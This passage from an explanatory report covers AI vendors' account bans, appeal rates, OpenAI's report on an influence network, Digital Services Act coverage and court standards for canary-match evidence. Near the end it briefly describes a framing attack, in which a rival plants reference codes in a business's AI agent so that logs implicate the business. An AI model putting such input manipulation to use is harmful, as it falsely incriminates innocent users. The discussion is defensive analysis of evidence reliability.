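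About 4.2 per cent of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in late 2024 and 3.3 per cent in late 2025, but 10.6 per cent did in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as bans increased almost eightfold, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. The totals are consistent with both explanations. They also combine bans for harmful conduct with bans for other reasons, such as opening an account in an unsupported country. In October 2026, for example, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported complaints from people who had verified their identity with Russian documents.

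An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that a ban was right. OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts on 5 June 2026 and declared its services recovered less than two hours after identifying the problem, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates. A support reply in the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* mentions a mass suspension on 5 July, probably a slip for 5 June, and suggests that one user's appeal might have been processed before the fix. A reviewer who sees only the original mistaken flag is likely to repeat the mistake.

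### What OpenAI published about a banned network

OpenAI banned a small network of ChatGPT accounts that had written posts for fake journalists and analysts, and described the network in *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025). The report named three organisations that the network claimed to represent, but it didn't name any individual or accuse a government.

The users wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, but someone else could have imitated both habits, as in older false-flag cases. The text the accounts had generated was better evidence, because it matched the posts and profiles of X accounts linked to the three organisations. Unlike an outside investigator, OpenAI could compare its logs with what had appeared in public.

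The match links the ChatGPT accounts to the posts but doesn't show who was using those accounts. One of the X accounts was created in 2014 and had been silent for years before it became active again in 2024. OpenAI thought this was typical of a hijacked account, so the original owner may have had nothing to do with the operation. OpenAI was right to describe the conduct without naming a person.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

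Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services to explain a moderation decision to the user it affects. Article 20 requires online platforms to handle complaints about such decisions, and Article 21 provides for settling disputes outside court. Article 23 deals with people who misuse the system.

The rules on misuse would help against someone who repeatedly made baseless reports about the furniture shop. OpenAI gives "manifestly unfounded notices" as an example of misuse that may lead to a penalty. But a framing attack supported by a real canary match wouldn't look unfounded, so the rules might not help against it.

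The EU Digital Services Act covers AI vendors only in part. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, customised versions called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. It doesn't list the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. Anthropic reports only on some aspects of Claude.ai. These reports don't establish exactly which services the law covers, but a business whose agent uses an API can't assume that it has the same rights as a ChatGPT user.

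On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that this was the first such designation for an AI chatbot. From January 2027, OpenAI must meet stricter duties, including risk assessments and independent audits. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says it is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the decision covers only the parts that retrieve information.

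The new duties may do little for a suspended customer, because only users of hosting services have a right to be given reasons, and only users of online platforms have a right to complain. Calling ChatGPT a search engine doesn't automatically make it either of these.

According to the European Commission, the DSA requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Those rates concern content moderation on the services covered, so they wouldn't show how often a vendor blamed the wrong account for harm done elsewhere. Anthropic's worldwide totals don't include an error rate for bans.

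OpenAI says in its letter that it counts warnings as suspensions and may record several penalties for one piece of content. The number of suspensions in its EU data is therefore not the number of users who lost access.

### What a court might ask

A vendor can close an account without meeting a court's standard of proof, but a police report or a lawsuit may bring the evidence before a judge. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* set out factors for judging scientific evidence, including the method's error rate. *HANSARD* treats this as a design goal and doesn't claim to meet the legal test. The EU laws it discusses leave admissibility to each country's procedures.

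The measured error rates for canary searches cover only accidental matches. If the furniture shop said that a rival had sent the signals to its agent, the 0.2 per cent rate from the stricter conversation test wouldn't show whether that was true. An expert should explain this before giving the figure, because a judge or jury could take it to mean there was a 99.8 per cent chance that the shop was guilty.

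The person accused may be unable to check how the evidence was produced. *HANSARD*, citing legal research by Wexler, states that defendants routinely can't inspect the proprietary systems used against them. OpenAI's moderation policy describes notices and appeals but doesn't offer users access to the evidence.

*HANSARD* partly addresses this problem, because it would let a vendor prove that log entries were genuine without revealing how its model works. The shop would still need to see the entries. If a stranger had sent its agent the reference code in a message, the log entry containing that message could be the shop's best defence.
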